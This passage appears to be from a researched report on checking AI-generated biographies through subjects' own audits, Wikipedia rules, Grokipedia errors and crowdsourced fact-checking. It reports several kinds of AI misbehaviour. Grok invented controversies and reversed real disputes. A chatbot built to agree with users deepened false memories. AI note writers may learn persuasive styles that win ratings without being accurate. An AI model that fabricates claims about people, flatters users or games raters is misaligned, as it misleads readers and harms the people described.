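| Radway and colleagues | Five inferences for each of 465 people | 48.8% accurate, 16.7% somewhat accurate, 3.6% neither, 30.9% inaccurate |

The first two rows count people or reports with an error, and the last two count single records or claims, so the rows are not comparable. All four studies treated the subject's verdict as final.

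A study by He and colleagues shows that people sometimes can't tell whether a record is about them. More than a quarter of the records gave too little information to tell whom they described, or were on pages that would not open. Of the rest, 57 percent were about the right person. The other 43 percent were name conflation or something close to it, since the services probably matched people who shared a name or a date of birth. The sample of 25 people is small and mostly young, as students made up more than three quarters of the larger group it came from.

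*The Accuracy of the Demographic Inferences Shown on Google's Ad Settings* (2018) compared the age and sex in Google's advertising profiles with what people said about themselves. Among people who were not logged in, Google got the age right for 17 percent of women and 6 percent of men who browsed other websites. These shares are low partly because Google often made no inference.

Radway and colleagues asked participants to explain what was wrong. A third of the errors in the models' inferences or reasoning were false assumptions about income, such as that someone in a wealthy area must be wealthy. The study included an unusually large number of people on low incomes. Wrong dates or times, including things that had once been true, made up 19 percent of the errors, and 12 percent applied to somebody else. For example, one model inferred from photographs of a participant's daughter that the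 participant herself owned or rode horses.

### Why the subject and the source disagree

When someone disputes the contents of a file, the usual suspicion is that either the person or the file is wrong. Two other explanations are possible, and each of the four needs a different remedy.

Sometimes the record is wrong, and the person it describes is the better source. Of the 356 patients who described a very serious mistake to Bell and colleagues, 23 had found notes about a different patient, in one case someone with the same name. Another 24 said that their doctor had documented a conversation that never took place. That is hard to prove, but Bell and colleagues cite a study that compared doctors' notes with sound recordings of visits by people trained to act as patients, and some of what the notes described had not happened. One of the reports that the National Consumer Law Center bought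 mixed up a volunteer with two other people.

Memory is sometimes wrong, as it was for most of the students' D grades and probably for some of the 37 people who withdrew their objections to a credit report. A document from the time of the event can settle whether a memory is correct, but a CV that the subject wrote last year only repeats what they remember.

A subject may also have a reason to give the wrong answer. People who dispute a debt may get a cheaper loan if they win, which could lead them to deny a true claim. Other people may prefer to leave false claims uncorrected. Many participants in *What do they know about me?* were relieved to find errors in their profiles and did not want to correct them, because the errors kept companies from knowing them. Some of Radway and colleagues' participants liked errors that flattered them, and one wrote of an overstated income, "I would like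 to have high income and have people think that." This participant still marked the claim as inaccurate, so people can enjoy a false claim without accepting it.

The same effect may be present, more weakly, across the whole study. Participants were comfortable with 66 percent of the inferences they called accurate and 27 percent of those they called extremely inaccurate. Radway and colleagues take this as a sign that people dislike errors, but the figures would look the same if people were more willing to call a claim accurate when they liked it. Keeping answers confidential and rewarding neither verdict would reduce the temptation to answer falsely, but would not remove it for claims about crimes, debts or addiction. Someone with a conviction and someone without one would both deny having one, so only court records can settle the question.

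Finally, some questions about a person's own life may have no correct answer. *Patient Use of a Comment Function in Electronic Health Records* examined 1,655 comments that patients attached to their records and found that about a third concerned errors, omissions or disagreements. One patient wrote that the injured foot was the left, not the right, which an examination can confirm. Another denied having agreed to start a medicine, but what counts as agreeing is partly open to interpretation. *Patients, clinicians and open notes* reports that patients also object to how clinicians describe their feelings. In a Swedish survey, *Errors, Omissions, and Offenses in the Health Record*, 51 percent of mental health patients reported an error, a larger share than among other patients. Their notes may contain more errors, or more judgements about mood and behaviour that a patient can reasonably reject.

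Vague claims cause the opposite problem, because almost anyone can accept them. Nearly a quarter of the inferences in Radway and colleagues' study were about "the user or someone close to them", and almost everyone is probably close to someone with a medical problem or a stressful job. People readily accept such general descriptions as accurate portraits of themselves, a tendency psychologists call the Barnum effect. Part of the 48.8 percent may therefore reflect how vaguely the models phrased their guesses.

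### When a false account changes the memory

A self-audit exposes subjects to fluent false statements about their own past, which could alter the memories used as ground truth. In the closest experiment, reported in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), 200 people watched a silent, two-and-a-half-minute video of an armed robbery. Most of them then answered 25 questions about it, five of which contained a false detail. One asked about a security camera where the robbers "dropped off the car", although they had arrived on foot.

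Some participants answered the questions on a form, some answered a chatbot that only read them out, and some answered a chatbot built on a language model. The researchers had told the last chatbot to agree with each answer and elaborate on it, so anyone who accepted the car was praised and given more details about it. A control group saw no misleading questions. All the groups then took a memory test and repeated it a week later. The table gives the average share of the five false details that people remembered as real.

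| Group | Straight after | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| No misleading questions | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Form | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Chatbot that read out the questions | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Chatbot that agreed and elaborated | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The agreeable chatbot had the largest effect, and people who used it were about twice as confident in their false memories as the control group. The gap in false memories between the two groups shrank from 26 points to 16 within a week, mainly because the control group's memories got worse. The 36.4 percent is an average over the five questions, though Chan and colleagues sometimes describe it as a share of users.

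These figures do not apply directly to self-audits. The participants had seen a stranger's crime once, whereas people know their own jobs much better. A subject who marks a list of claims is also more like the participants who filled in a form than like someone a chatbot congratulates on every mistake. Someone who argues with a chatbot about their past is at greater risk of being misled, particularly if the chatbot tends to agree with its users.

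People can still form false memories of their own lives. Chan and colleagues summarise experiments in which psychologists tried to persuade people that they had been lost in a shopping mall as children. In the original study, 25 percent of participants came to report the false event, as did 35 percent in a recent, larger replication. An analysis of eight experiments of this type, with 423 participants, classed 30 percent as having formed a false memory and another 23 percent as having accepted to some degree that the event happened. The share who formed a false memory rose to 46 percent when the experimenters included true details about the person, asked the person to imagine the scene, and showed no photograph of the event.

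A model-written memoir can meet these conditions rather well. Renze argues that her audit and Chan and colleagues' study cover the two halves of the risk, because the models in hers produced the kind of false past that people in theirs accepted. Her generated diary placed invented events among real people and places. She could probably say at once that she never sailed across an ocean, but it would be harder to rule out a quiet conversation with a real friend 20 years ago, and reading the scene several times might make it feel familiar.

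The simplest protection is for subjects to write down what they know before they read the model's account. LMP2 had participants type in the true values first. Subjects should also be able to answer "I don't remember", and should mark the claims before they discuss them with the chatbot.

### Which claims a subject can settle

The verdicts below are based on this evidence and on a judgement about how the person learns each fact. "Enough" means that errors should be rare, not that there are none. A tester who has documents for some of the claims can estimate how often the subject is wrong and correct for it. If a claim needs a document and there is none, the subject should mark it undecidable.

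| Claim | Subject's word | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Current employer, occupation and home town | Enough | People use these facts constantly |
| Names of spouse, children and siblings | Enough | As above |
| Schools attended and degrees earned | Enough | Easy to remember, though a subject who has exaggerated them elsewhere has a motive |
| Having written a certain book or won a certain prize | Enough | A person can hardly forget or imagine it |
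| Date and place of birth | Enough, unless a document disagrees | Second-hand, but often repeated |
| Hour of birth, ancestry, parents' early lives | Needs a document | The subject knows these only from others |
| Years of past jobs and moves | Needs a document | People remember the event better than the date |
| Grades, test scores, past income | Needs a document | Memory leans towards the flattering answer |
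| Height and weight | Needs a measurement | As above |
| Having voted in a certain election | Needs an official record | Some non-voters say they voted |
| Diagnoses, test results, blood type | Needs a document | The subject may have misunderstood or never been told |
| Convictions, debts, addictions | Needs a document | Strong motive to deny a true claim |
| Minor events long ago | Needs a document from the time | A plausible account can create a false memory |
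| What somebody agreed to or meant in a conversation | Should not be used | Even a recording may leave room for interpretation |
| Character, reputation, influence | Should not be used | There is no fact to check |
| Claims about "you or someone close to you" | Should not be used | True of almost everyone |

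## Disputes between encyclopedias and the people they describe

Benchmarks such as FActScore check a model's claims about people against Wikipedia. Wikipedia's editors do not accept a person's unpublished statements about their own life, even on something that person could settle at once, such as whether they are still married. This has led to public disputes, and the editors were right in some of them.

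### Wikipedia's rules for articles about people

The central rule is verifiability. A claim belongs in an article only if readers can check that a reliable published source supports it, so editors leave out many true but unpublished claims. A subject's email fails this test because readers cannot look it up, and the editors, most of whom are volunteers working under pseudonyms, often cannot tell who sent it.

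Wikipedia's verifiability policy makes an exception for what people publish about themselves. Editors may cite someone's own website or social media account for facts about that person, as long as nobody seriously doubts who wrote it and the claim is not extraordinary, unduly self-serving or about other people. For example, they may cite a chemist's website for the chemist's place of birth, but not for a claim that a rival stole an idea.

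A separate guideline strongly discourages people from editing articles about themselves. They may remove vandalism and fix obvious mistakes, but should propose any other changes on the article's talk page, a public page where editors discuss the article.

Wikipedia's strictest rule, in its policy on biographies of living persons, requires editors to remove any contentious claim about a living person that is unsourced or poorly sourced, immediately and without discussing it first. This makes it much easier for subjects to get a false claim deleted than to get a true one added, because they can have an unsourced accusation removed just by pointing out that it has no source, but they need a published source to add a missing fact.

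### Seigenthaler, Roth and Mandel

Wikipedia adopted the policy on living people in December 2005, after a scandal over its article on John Seigenthaler, a retired newspaper editor who had worked for Robert Kennedy in the early 1960s. An anonymous user had created the short article that May. It said that Seigenthaler had briefly been a suspect in the assassinations of both John and Robert Kennedy, and that he had lived in the Soviet Union from 1971 to 1984. Neither statement was true, and Seigenthaler had been one of Robert Kennedy's pallbearers. A few days later another editor corrected a spelling mistake and left the rest. The text stayed up for about four months, and for longer on websites that copied Wikipedia.

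Seigenthaler learned of the article from a friend, got the text removed and wrote about the incident in USA Today that November. A critic of Wikipedia then traced the anonymous user's internet address to a delivery company in Nashville, where a manager admitted writing the article as a joke on a colleague.

The article cited no source for the accusation, so the verifiability rule would have kept it out if anyone had applied the rule. Seigenthaler could tell the article was false without doing any research. A stranger had little basis for judging it, and the editor who fixed the spelling evidently noticed nothing wrong.

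Philip Roth disputed a claim that did have sources. His novel *The Human Stain* (2000) is about Coleman Silk, a professor who has hidden that he is Black and loses his job over a remark that others take as racist. In 2012 Wikipedia's article on the novel said that the life of the critic Anatole Broyard had allegedly inspired the book. Roth asked Wikipedia, through an intermediary, to delete the claim. An administrator replied that an author was the greatest authority on his own work, but that Wikipedia still needed secondary sources.

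Roth responded with an open letter on The New Yorker's website. He wrote that he had based the story on something that happened to a friend, the Princeton sociologist Melvin Tumin. Tumin had asked his class whether two students who never attended were "spooks", meaning ghosts. Both turned out to be Black, and the university investigated him for using a word that is also a racial slur. Editors soon added Roth's account to the article and cited the letter.

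The letter proved that the statement came from Roth and fixed his wording in public, where other people could challenge it, but it contained no more evidence about what he had been thinking than his private request did. The administrator was also partly right about the original claim. Roth could settle what he remembered having in mind, but that did not determine whether Silk resembles Broyard or change the fact that several reviewers had compared the two.

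In December 2022, the Wikipedia article on the novelist Emily St. John Mandel still said that she was married, although she had divorced. She had heard that she would need a published interview to get this corrected, so she asked on Twitter whether a journalist would interview her. Slate published a short interview in which she said that she was divorced, and editors updated the article.

Mandel might not have needed the interview, because Wikipedia's exception for self-published statements could have covered a post from her own account. But the exception does not cover claims about other people, and a divorce also involves a former husband. Either way, the evidence was her own word. The rule kept a false statement in the article until a magazine repeated what she had already said in public.

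### When the subject is the worse source

The same rule has stopped subjects from making their own histories more flattering. In December 2005 Wired reported that Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's best-known founder, had edited his own biography 18 times. Some of his edits removed phrases that described Larry Sanger, an early employee, as a co-founder. Wales regarded himself as the sole founder, but Wikipedia's own early press releases had named both men. Other editors restored the description of Sanger as a co-founder, and Wales said he regretted the changes.

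If Wales audited a model's biography of himself, he might mark "founded Wikipedia with Larry Sanger" as false, while Sanger would mark the same claim as true. A benchmark that relied only on each subject's answers would then score the claim as both true and false, and its developers would have to check the press releases to determine which man is right.

Albert Speer, Hitler's architect and armaments minister, falsified his own past in the bestselling memoirs he wrote after leaving prison in 1966. He denied having known about the Holocaust, and historians needed decades to disprove his account from documents. The European Digital Media Observatory reports that the historian Richard Evans found some of Speer's falsehoods in Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by an AI model, although an award-winning book had already corrected them. Evans complained that Grokipedia gave chatroom comments the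 same standing as serious scholarship.

### How many articles contain errors

The best-known survey of people with a stake in particular Wikipedia articles is *Measuring Public Relations Wikipedia Engagement* (2012), by the public relations researcher Marcia DiStaso. She questioned 1,284 public relations professionals, and 60 percent said they had found factual errors in the article about their company or client.

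Critics on Wikipedia objected to the denominator of the 60 percent figure. Only about a third of all respondents had reported errors. The calculation left out people whose organisation had no article, which is reasonable, but also people who did not know whether their article contained errors. Somebody who has never noticed a problem is more likely to answer "don't know" than somebody who has spent weeks trying to get one fixed. The sample probably also overrepresented people who had found errors, because respondents volunteered while their profession was arguing with Wikipedia over whether they should be allowed to edit clients' articles. Nobody checked the errors they reported.

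Even if the 60 percent were exact, it would be the share of articles with at least one error, which can be high when very few claims are false. Suppose an article makes 100 claims and each has a 1 percent chance of being false, independently of the others. The chance of at least one error is then

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.63

An error rate of 1 percent is therefore enough to produce DiStaso's result.

For *Can History Be Open Source?* (2006), the historian Roy Rosenzweig checked 25 Wikipedia biographies of Americans himself and found clear factual errors in only four. Most were small, such as a wrong date for one of the landscape architect Frederick Law Olmsted's jobs. Rosenzweig also found a popular legend that Haym Salomon, a financier of the American Revolution, lent the government a fortune of his own that it never repaid. Two commercial encyclopedias, Encarta and Britannica, repeated the legend.

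The two studies cannot show whether subjects or outside experts are better at finding errors, because they covered different articles. Rosenzweig checked articles about people who were all long dead. A historian who knows the scholarship can catch a legend that several encyclopedias repeat, as Rosenzweig did with Salomon, but would probably miss a wrong detail that no document contradicts. DiStaso's respondents would know such details about their own organisations, but their employers paid them to protect a reputation.

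### What people found in their Grokipedia articles

Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia on 27 October 2025 as a rival to Wikipedia, which Musk considers too left-wing. xAI's model, Grok, writes the articles, and readers can only suggest changes. *What did Elon change?* (Triedman and Mantzarlis, 2025) found that much of the text derives from Wikipedia, though Grokipedia's articles are much longer. In a random sample, Grok had mostly rewritten Wikipedia's best articles, particularly those on biography, politics, society and history.

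People who checked their own entries mostly found that the basic facts were correct and the errors were in what Grok had added. Charlie Savage, a reporter at The New York Times, looked himself up in January 2026. He confirms in *Grokipedia's Politicized Hallucinations (About Me)* that the details of his career were accurate, including the level of honours of his first degree. The section on controversies was largely made up. One passage described a July 2020 article by Savage and a rebuttal in the conservative magazine National Review, but neither existed. The rebuttal supposedly accused him of quoting selectively from a plea agreement that was not made until 19 August. In reality, Savage had criticised the National Review writer, who admitted a mistake in a column and wrote that Savage had been right to point it out. Grok's own footnote led to that column.

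A second invented dispute, with the Washington Examiner, also reversed a real one in which Savage had demanded a correction. These errors mix up people's roles, as Copilot did when it described the court reporter Martin Bernklau as a criminal. Savage believes that Grok was instructed to include conservative criticism and made some up when it found too little. That would fit the contrast between his career details and the controversies, but he could not see the instructions. He also has an interest in rejecting claims that he is biased. His case is still strong because it rests on missing articles and on dates, which others can check.

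The writer Sue Burke found that her Grokipedia entry credited her with a translation prize she had not won. The error came from a magazine page, cited in the footnote, that mentioned both her name and the prize. The entry also dated her brief move to Austin, Texas, to around 1980, but she lived in Milwaukee until 1998 and spent only the following year in Austin.

Burke has no children. Grokipedia described her as keeping her family life private and added that "no children are mentioned in available biographical accounts". She took this as a hint that she has children and hides them. A scorer who checks one claim at a time would probably accept the sentence because it may be literally true, but Burke could see that it was misleading.

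Grok also tends to add causal explanations. Burke's entry said that certain freelance jobs had refined her style, but she got those jobs because she already had the skills. In *Grokipedia*, Sanger describes a similar error from the week of the launch, when his entry implied that his father's work as a seabird biologist had helped make Sanger an agnostic. Sanger, who gave the entry a C, also says it wrongly called his family only nominally religious. He is a good witness on both points, but he is less reliable when he calls it a lie that he opposed letting anybody edit Wikipedia, because he is a party to a twenty-year dispute over his part in its founding.

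Some false claims came from published sources. Renée DiResta, who studies online manipulation, found that her entry accused her former team at Stanford of censoring 22 million tweets during the 2020 election. *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities* explains that the claim was false but had entered the Congressional record through a witness's written testimony, so a scorer who searched for support would have found it there. PolitiFact, a fact-checking site, found that Grokipedia cited a 2017 list of Canadian rock songs for its claim that the singer Feist's father died in May 2021. The list cannot support that claim, but the bad citation does not show that the claim is false.

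The fullest count of errors comes from Bill Adair, the journalist who founded PolitiFact. Adair (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, found 32 errors in a 5,600-word Grokipedia article about himself that was labeled "fact-checked by Grok". He found none in his 700-word Wikipedia article. He judged that only seven of the 32 errors were outright inventions, including an award from Manhattan College. A second Grokipedia article combined his career with that of a baseball player of the same name who died in 2002. It described him as having played in the minor leagues for 19 years before founding PolitiFact, and it contained more errors than he could count.

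Adair does not count the true claims. If the longer article makes one claim every 10 to 15 words, its 32 errors would mean an error rate of roughly 6 to 9 percent, compared with 57 percent for ChatGPT's biography of Gareth Saunders in 2023. The comparison favours Grok, which could copy from Wikipedia and search the web, and which repeated itself a great deal, explaining PolitiFact's rating scale eight times. Even at that rate, a long article gives readers dozens of false statements they have no means of spotting. Adair also notes that his Wikipedia article, though free of errors, dwells on trivial events and leaves out criticism of his work.

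Grokipedia also relies more on what people publish about themselves. Ethan Zuckerman, the media scholar whose friends ChatGPT had falsely credited with Nobel prizes, compared his Grokipedia and Wikipedia entries in Prospect's *Elon Musk versus Wikipedia continues an age-old battle over truth* (2025). His own website was the source for 23 of the 98 citations on Grokipedia and 3 of the 29 on Wikipedia. This gave Grok more material, but it still invented the subtitle of his first book.

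### How Grokipedia handles corrections

To propose a correction, a reader registers, highlights the passage, and submits a change with a source. Grok approves or rejects the change, and a public log on each article records the decision. Zuckerman submitted a correction to the subtitle this way. DiResta says Grok took about two weeks to fix her entry after she reported the errors.

Savage's case shows how Grok treats a subject's own account. *Fixing Grokipedia's Fake News* (Savage, 2026) recounts that a Wikipedia editor who uses the pseudonym Virginia Belmont offered to show Grok Savage's blog post and ask it to make any necessary corrections. Grok refused on the grounds that the request was too vague and that the blog post was a self-published source from the subject, possibly written to counter criticism.

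Savage considered this reasonable as a general policy, but noted that no independent source will ever state that an article was never written or that a quarrel never took place. He suggested that Belmont try again, disputing only one false claim and adding a US Department of Justice press release that gave the date of the plea agreement. Grok deleted the claim, and this time called the same blog post reliable because it came from the subject.

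The press release probably explains the different verdict, but the second request was also narrower. Belmont tried each version only once, and a language model might give a different answer to the same request another day. Savage later submitted corrections himself. Some were rejected, but he eventually got most of the false claims changed or removed.

Savage had to disprove a false claim that Grokipedia had already published. Wikipedia's policy would have spared him this work because it requires editors to provide a source for contentious claims about living people. He could have asked for the whole section to be deleted there because the articles it described did not exist.

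CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026) reports that Grok accepted 70 percent of the edits people suggested and two thirds of those it suggested itself. By then, its own suggestions made up more than three quarters of the total. The acceptance rates are poor evidence of accuracy because nobody checked whether the accepted changes were true. *Wikipedia and Grokipedia* (2026) found that only 4,730 of some 875,000 pages had received proposed edits in the first month.

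Grokipedia stopped deciding on suggested edits after about 24 April 2026, according to *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone* (DiResta and Robertson, 2026), which examined 34,519 pages with suggested edits. By August, 13,002 suggestions were waiting. Copies of about 480 pages saved before and after that April date showed no changes to the text, so Grok had not been correcting articles without recording it. Before the reviews stopped, Grok had approved 76.5 percent of factual updates.

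The log was also unreliable. After Grok rewrote the encyclopedia in March, many accepted edits appeared as rejected because the passages they referred to no longer existed. In the log for the article on the actress Prunella Scales, nine of ten approved edits had changed to "rejected", although the article seemed to include their content. Anyone using the log to study which corrections succeed would therefore get wrong results.

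Grok began reviewing suggestions again in late September, according to CHIP Online's *Aylarca sessiz kalan Grokipedia yeniden uyandı* (2026). A redesigned Grokipedia was out by 1 October, according to IT之家's *马斯克的AI维基百科Grokipedia推出v0.3版本* (2026). So for about five months, a person with a false biography on Grokipedia had no way to get it corrected on the site. Adair published his count of 32 errors a month after reviews resumed.

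### Scoring models against an encyclopedia or the subject

A benchmark inherits the mistakes in its ground truth. The table shows how this applies to claims a model might have made in these cases.

| Claim by a model | Verdict from Wikipedia | Verdict from the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Seigenthaler lived in the Soviet Union (asked in summer 2005) | True, which is wrong | False, which is right |
| Mandel is married (asked just before the Slate interview) | True, which is wrong | False, which is right |
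| Wales founded Wikipedia with Sanger | True, which is right | False from Wales, which is wrong |
| Speer knew nothing of the Holocaust | False, which is right | True, which is wrong |
| Broyard inspired Coleman Silk | Depends on how editors weigh reviewers against Roth | False, with only Roth's word for it |

Omissions can also cause correct answers to be marked wrong. If Mandel's article had not mentioned her marriage, it would have contained no error, but a scorer that rejects unsupported claims would still have marked down a model that correctly described her as divorced.

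Wikipedia has good reasons to reject a subject's unpublished account. Its readers cannot question the subject, its editors cannot investigate motives, and some of the people who write in are impostors or have something to hide. Under a rule of trusting subjects, Speer's version of his life would have stood. A published source also remains available after the subject dies, and editors can use it to settle a dispute between two people who remember the same event differently.

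A self-audit avoids several of these difficulties. The tester knows who the subject is, can ask follow-up questions, and need not publish the answers. Someone checking a model's claims in private also has less to gain from lying than someone editing a public biography. Subjects know if they divorced last month, or if they never won a prize that the model says they won. Requiring a published source for such facts only adds delay, as it did for Mandel.

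Web search makes the subject's check more valuable. DiResta and Robertson cite a March 2026 analysis that found about 356,000 citations of Grokipedia in the answers of ChatGPT, Google's AI Mode and other assistants, compared with roughly 25 million for Wikipedia. A scorer that looks for evidence on the web could also find a Grokipedia article and accept something Grok made up as support for another model's claim. An evaluator can guard against this by recording the subject's verdict separately from the result of checking sources. Where the two differ, a document from the time, such as the press release that dated the plea agreement in Savage's case, is better evidence than either.

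## What crowdsourced fact-checking shows about lay judges

Wikipedia's editors ask for a published source to support a claim, while in a self-audit the person the claim describes judges whether it is true. Some social media platforms ask a crowd of ordinary users, most of whom have no first-hand knowledge of the matter. Researchers have compared such crowds with professional fact-checkers.

### When errors cancel and when they don't

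Suppose each judge is right about 60 percent of claims, and their errors are independent, so that one judge's mistake makes another's no more likely. Three judges who vote reach the right verdict if all three are right or exactly two are:

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648

With more judges the majority improves further, because their errors point in different directions and mostly cancel.

Now suppose a quarter of the claims are misleading, and each judge is right about 30 percent of those and 70 percent of the rest. Each judge is still right about 60 percent of all the claims.

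| Judges | Majority right, independent errors | Majority right, shared errors | Misleading claims only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 30% |
| 5 | 68% | 67% | 16% |
| 25 | 85% | 74% | 2% |
| 101 | 98% | 75% | 0% |

When judges share the same errors, no crowd can do better than 75 percent, and adding judges makes the verdict on the misleading claims worse. Chatbot biographies contain many such claims. ChatGPT wrongly credited Ethan Zuckerman with a master's degree from Harvard, and a hundred strangers would probably find that plausible because he has taught there.

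### Two experiments with news articles

*Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known evidence in favour of crowds. The researchers asked 1,128 Americans to rate the accuracy of articles from a set of 207 that Facebook's software had flagged for checking. Each person saw the headline and opening sentence of 20 articles, and half also saw the publisher's web address. Three professional fact-checkers researched every article.

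The three fact-checkers often disagreed. The average correlation between their accuracy ratings was 0.62, and all three gave the same verdict on only 49 percent of the articles. Allen and colleagues then averaged the ratings of small groups balanced between Democrats and Republicans. When people knew the publisher, the average rating from a group of eight had a correlation of 0.58 with the fact-checkers' average, which is not significantly lower than 0.62. Groups that did not know the publisher needed 12 people to do as well. For groups of 22 who knew the publisher, the correlation was 0.66.

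This does not quite mean that 22 amateurs beat a professional, because the average of three fact-checkers is less noisy than any one of them and so easier to agree with. If the three are about equally good, a fourth of the same quality should correlate at about 0.72 with their average. The crowd came close to that after reading two sentences per article, and ten ratings cost roughly 90 cents.

Individual participants often misjudged the headlines. Removing the half with less political knowledge did not significantly improve the collective judgments of a group of 26, which suggests that the weaker raters' errors were mostly random and cancelled out.

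Godel, Sanderson and colleagues (2021), in *Moderating with the Mob*, found weaker results with fresh news. They had professional fact-checkers and about 90 ordinary Americans judge each of 135 popular articles within 72 hours of publication. The fact-checkers' most common verdict counted as correct. Crowds that used simple voting matched it less than 63 percent of the time, while a single fact-checker matched the others 72.8 percent of the time. Crowds of people with high political knowledge reached 64 percent. The best machine-learning methods for combining the answers reached 68 percent on a set of articles where a single fact-checker reached 69.4 percent.

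*A Modest Ox* (Tech Policy Press, 2021), written by members of Godel's team, discusses the difference. The articles in the team's study all came from low-quality sites known for false stories, whereas Facebook's selection included mainstream news, which people judge more accurately. Many of Facebook's articles were months or years old, so their accuracy was already well established. Godel and colleagues also showed people the whole article instead of just the headline and opening sentence.

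The choice of articles and their age could both lead readers to make the same errors. A story written to deceive will mislead many readers in the same way, and on the day it is published nobody can remember having seen a correction. But the two experiments differ in all these respects at once, so they cannot show which matters most. A false biography of a private person is more like the fresh news, except that a correction may never appear.

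### How Community Notes selects notes

Community Notes, on the social network X (formerly Twitter), is the most prominent crowdsourced fact-checking system. Contributors write short notes on posts they consider misleading, and other contributors rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note to everyone only if contributors who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

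An early version, called Birdwatch, recommended a note when 84 percent of its ratings were helpful, which a coordinated group could exploit. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the method that replaced it. It predicts each rating, on a scale from 0 (not helpful) to 1 (helpful), as

predicted rating = μ + i(u) + i(n) + f(u) × f(n)

- μ is the general tendency of raters to call notes helpful.
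- i(u) is how generous rater u is.
- f(u) and f(n) are the viewpoints of the rater and the note. Their product is positive when the two match.
- i(n) is the helpfulness that remains once the other terms have explained what they can.

A program estimates all these numbers from past ratings alone, without data on raters' politics, but the viewpoint scores largely line up with left and right. According to *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026), a note appears only if its i(n) is at least 0.40 and it meets some other conditions.

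Suppose μ + i(u) is 0.3 for every rater and each rater's viewpoint is either 1 or −1. All 90 raters on one side call note A helpful, and all 10 on the other call it unhelpful. Solving 0.3 + i(n) + f(n) = 1 and 0.3 + i(n) − f(n) = 0 gives an i(n) of 0.2. Note B gets 80 percent helpful ratings from each side, so its f(n) is 0 and its i(n) is 0.5. The old rule would have recommended A, with 90 percent approval, and rejected B, whereas the new rule recommends only B.

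The real program also pulls i(n) towards zero when a note has few ratings, as if every note began with about nine neutral ones. Laprevotte's formula implies that a note's ratings must average 0.76 above what the other terms predict if it has 10 ratings, but only 0.44 if it has 100. This protects against flukes and small organised groups, but it also holds back many good notes. Of about 530,000 notes that met every other condition Laprevotte examined, a third had good enough ratings but too few of them.

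Requiring agreement between opposed groups removes errors that only one side makes, but not errors that both sides share, such as the legend about Haym Salomon's fortune.

### Accuracy, speed and coverage

Community Notes have done well where researchers have checked their facts. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026), by Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who work on the system at X, cites a 2024 study by Matthew Allen and colleagues in the medical journal JAMA. The study found 97 percent of the notes it examined on COVID-19 and vaccines entirely accurate. That subject has a great deal of published evidence, and the crowd does not work from its own knowledge alone. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) points out that the notes frequently rely on professional fact-checkers.

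Crowdsourced notes are slow to appear. Laprevotte cites an average of 26 hours between a post and its note, by which time most people who will see the post have already seen it. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study by the think tank R Street of notes from September 2025 to March 2026, gives a median of about six hours for notes that received a verdict. The two figures are compatible, since R Street counts from the writing of the note, and a few very slow cases raise an average much more than a median. Professional fact-checkers can be slower still, with a median delay of four days during the 2022 US midterm elections.

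X can also withdraw a note after contributors have approved it. Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026), in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, studied 437,396 notes from late 2022 to mid-2024. X displayed 10 percent of them and later withdrew 30 percent of those. Once a note became visible, contributors who usually disagreed with its writer rated it more negatively. A note's loss of agreement is therefore poor evidence that anyone found a mistake in it.

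Most doubtful posts never get a note that the public can see. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) covers 29,294 posts that users asked X's chatbot Grok to verify in January and February 2026. Contributors had written notes on 15.6 percent of them, and X was displaying a note on 3.3 percent. Many of these posts needed no correction, since Grok rated as true 51 percent of those on which it gave a clear verdict. NewsGuard, a company that monitors misinformation, provides a better measure of missed falsehoods. It found that 93.1 percent of false claims about the 2026 US midterms had no note, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026).

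X displays only Community Notes that call a post misleading, so none of the 2,981 notes confirming posts in Wack and Warren's collection could appear. A post without a note may be true, too obscure to attract raters, or still waiting for a verdict. Unlike a self-audit, Community Notes therefore can't supply an error rate.

### Notes written by AI

Since September 2025, X has let outside developers' AI programs propose notes, but human contributors still decide which ones appear. In R Street's data, X displayed 18.0 percent of the AI notes and 8.9 percent of the human ones. Miller and colleagues report that by June 2026, X's own AI writer produced 41 percent of all proposed notes and 52 percent of the displayed ones. By September 2026, a year after the first AI writer joined, the number of notes displayed each day had risen by 86 percent.

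AI and human writers choose different posts, so their success rates are hard to compare. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI writer for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Raters on the left, in the centre and on the right all scored the AI notes higher on average. Among people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes had an average helpfulness score of 0.21 and the human notes 0.18. Raters thought the AI notes used more neutral language and better sources.

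These results measure what raters find helpful, and nobody in the experiment independently checked whether the notes were true. This matters more for X's note-writing system because it relies on ratings. One of its models learned from notes that people had found helpful, another predicts whether raters will approve a draft, and a third deletes notes that get poor early ratings. The system searches for sources and checks some of them, so it should usually win approval by being right. But if it learns a style that persuades people on both sides even when the facts are wrong, their agreement becomes weaker evidence of accuracy.

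Relying on a few AI writers creates a similar risk. DiResta (2026) reports in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* that X itself runs the six AI writers that dominate the system. A few related models may repeat the same mistake across many notes, while thousands of human writers make different ones.

### Many uninformed judges or one informed judge

Crowdsourced fact-checking combines the judgments of many people, usually none with direct knowledge of the claim, while a self-audit relies on one person who has that knowledge. If that person judges 95 percent of the claims correctly, matching their accuracy by majority vote would take about 65 strangers who are each right 60 percent of the time and whose errors are independent. For a fact like Adam Kalai's birthday, strangers without a source could only guess, so no number of them would be enough.

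When several people judge a claim, their disagreement warns that the verdict may be wrong. In Allen and colleagues' experiment, a group of 26 rated a true article above one that was not true in about 90% of cases when the fact-checkers had been unanimous, and in about 75% when they had not. One person judging claims about their own life gives no such warning, because an answer of "false" doesn't show whether they are certain or half guessing.

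Collecting more self-audits does not solve this problem. Each subject judges a different life, so the others cannot outvote a subject who is mistaken. Averaging over a thousand subjects would also leave in place the flattering bias found in the studies of school grades.
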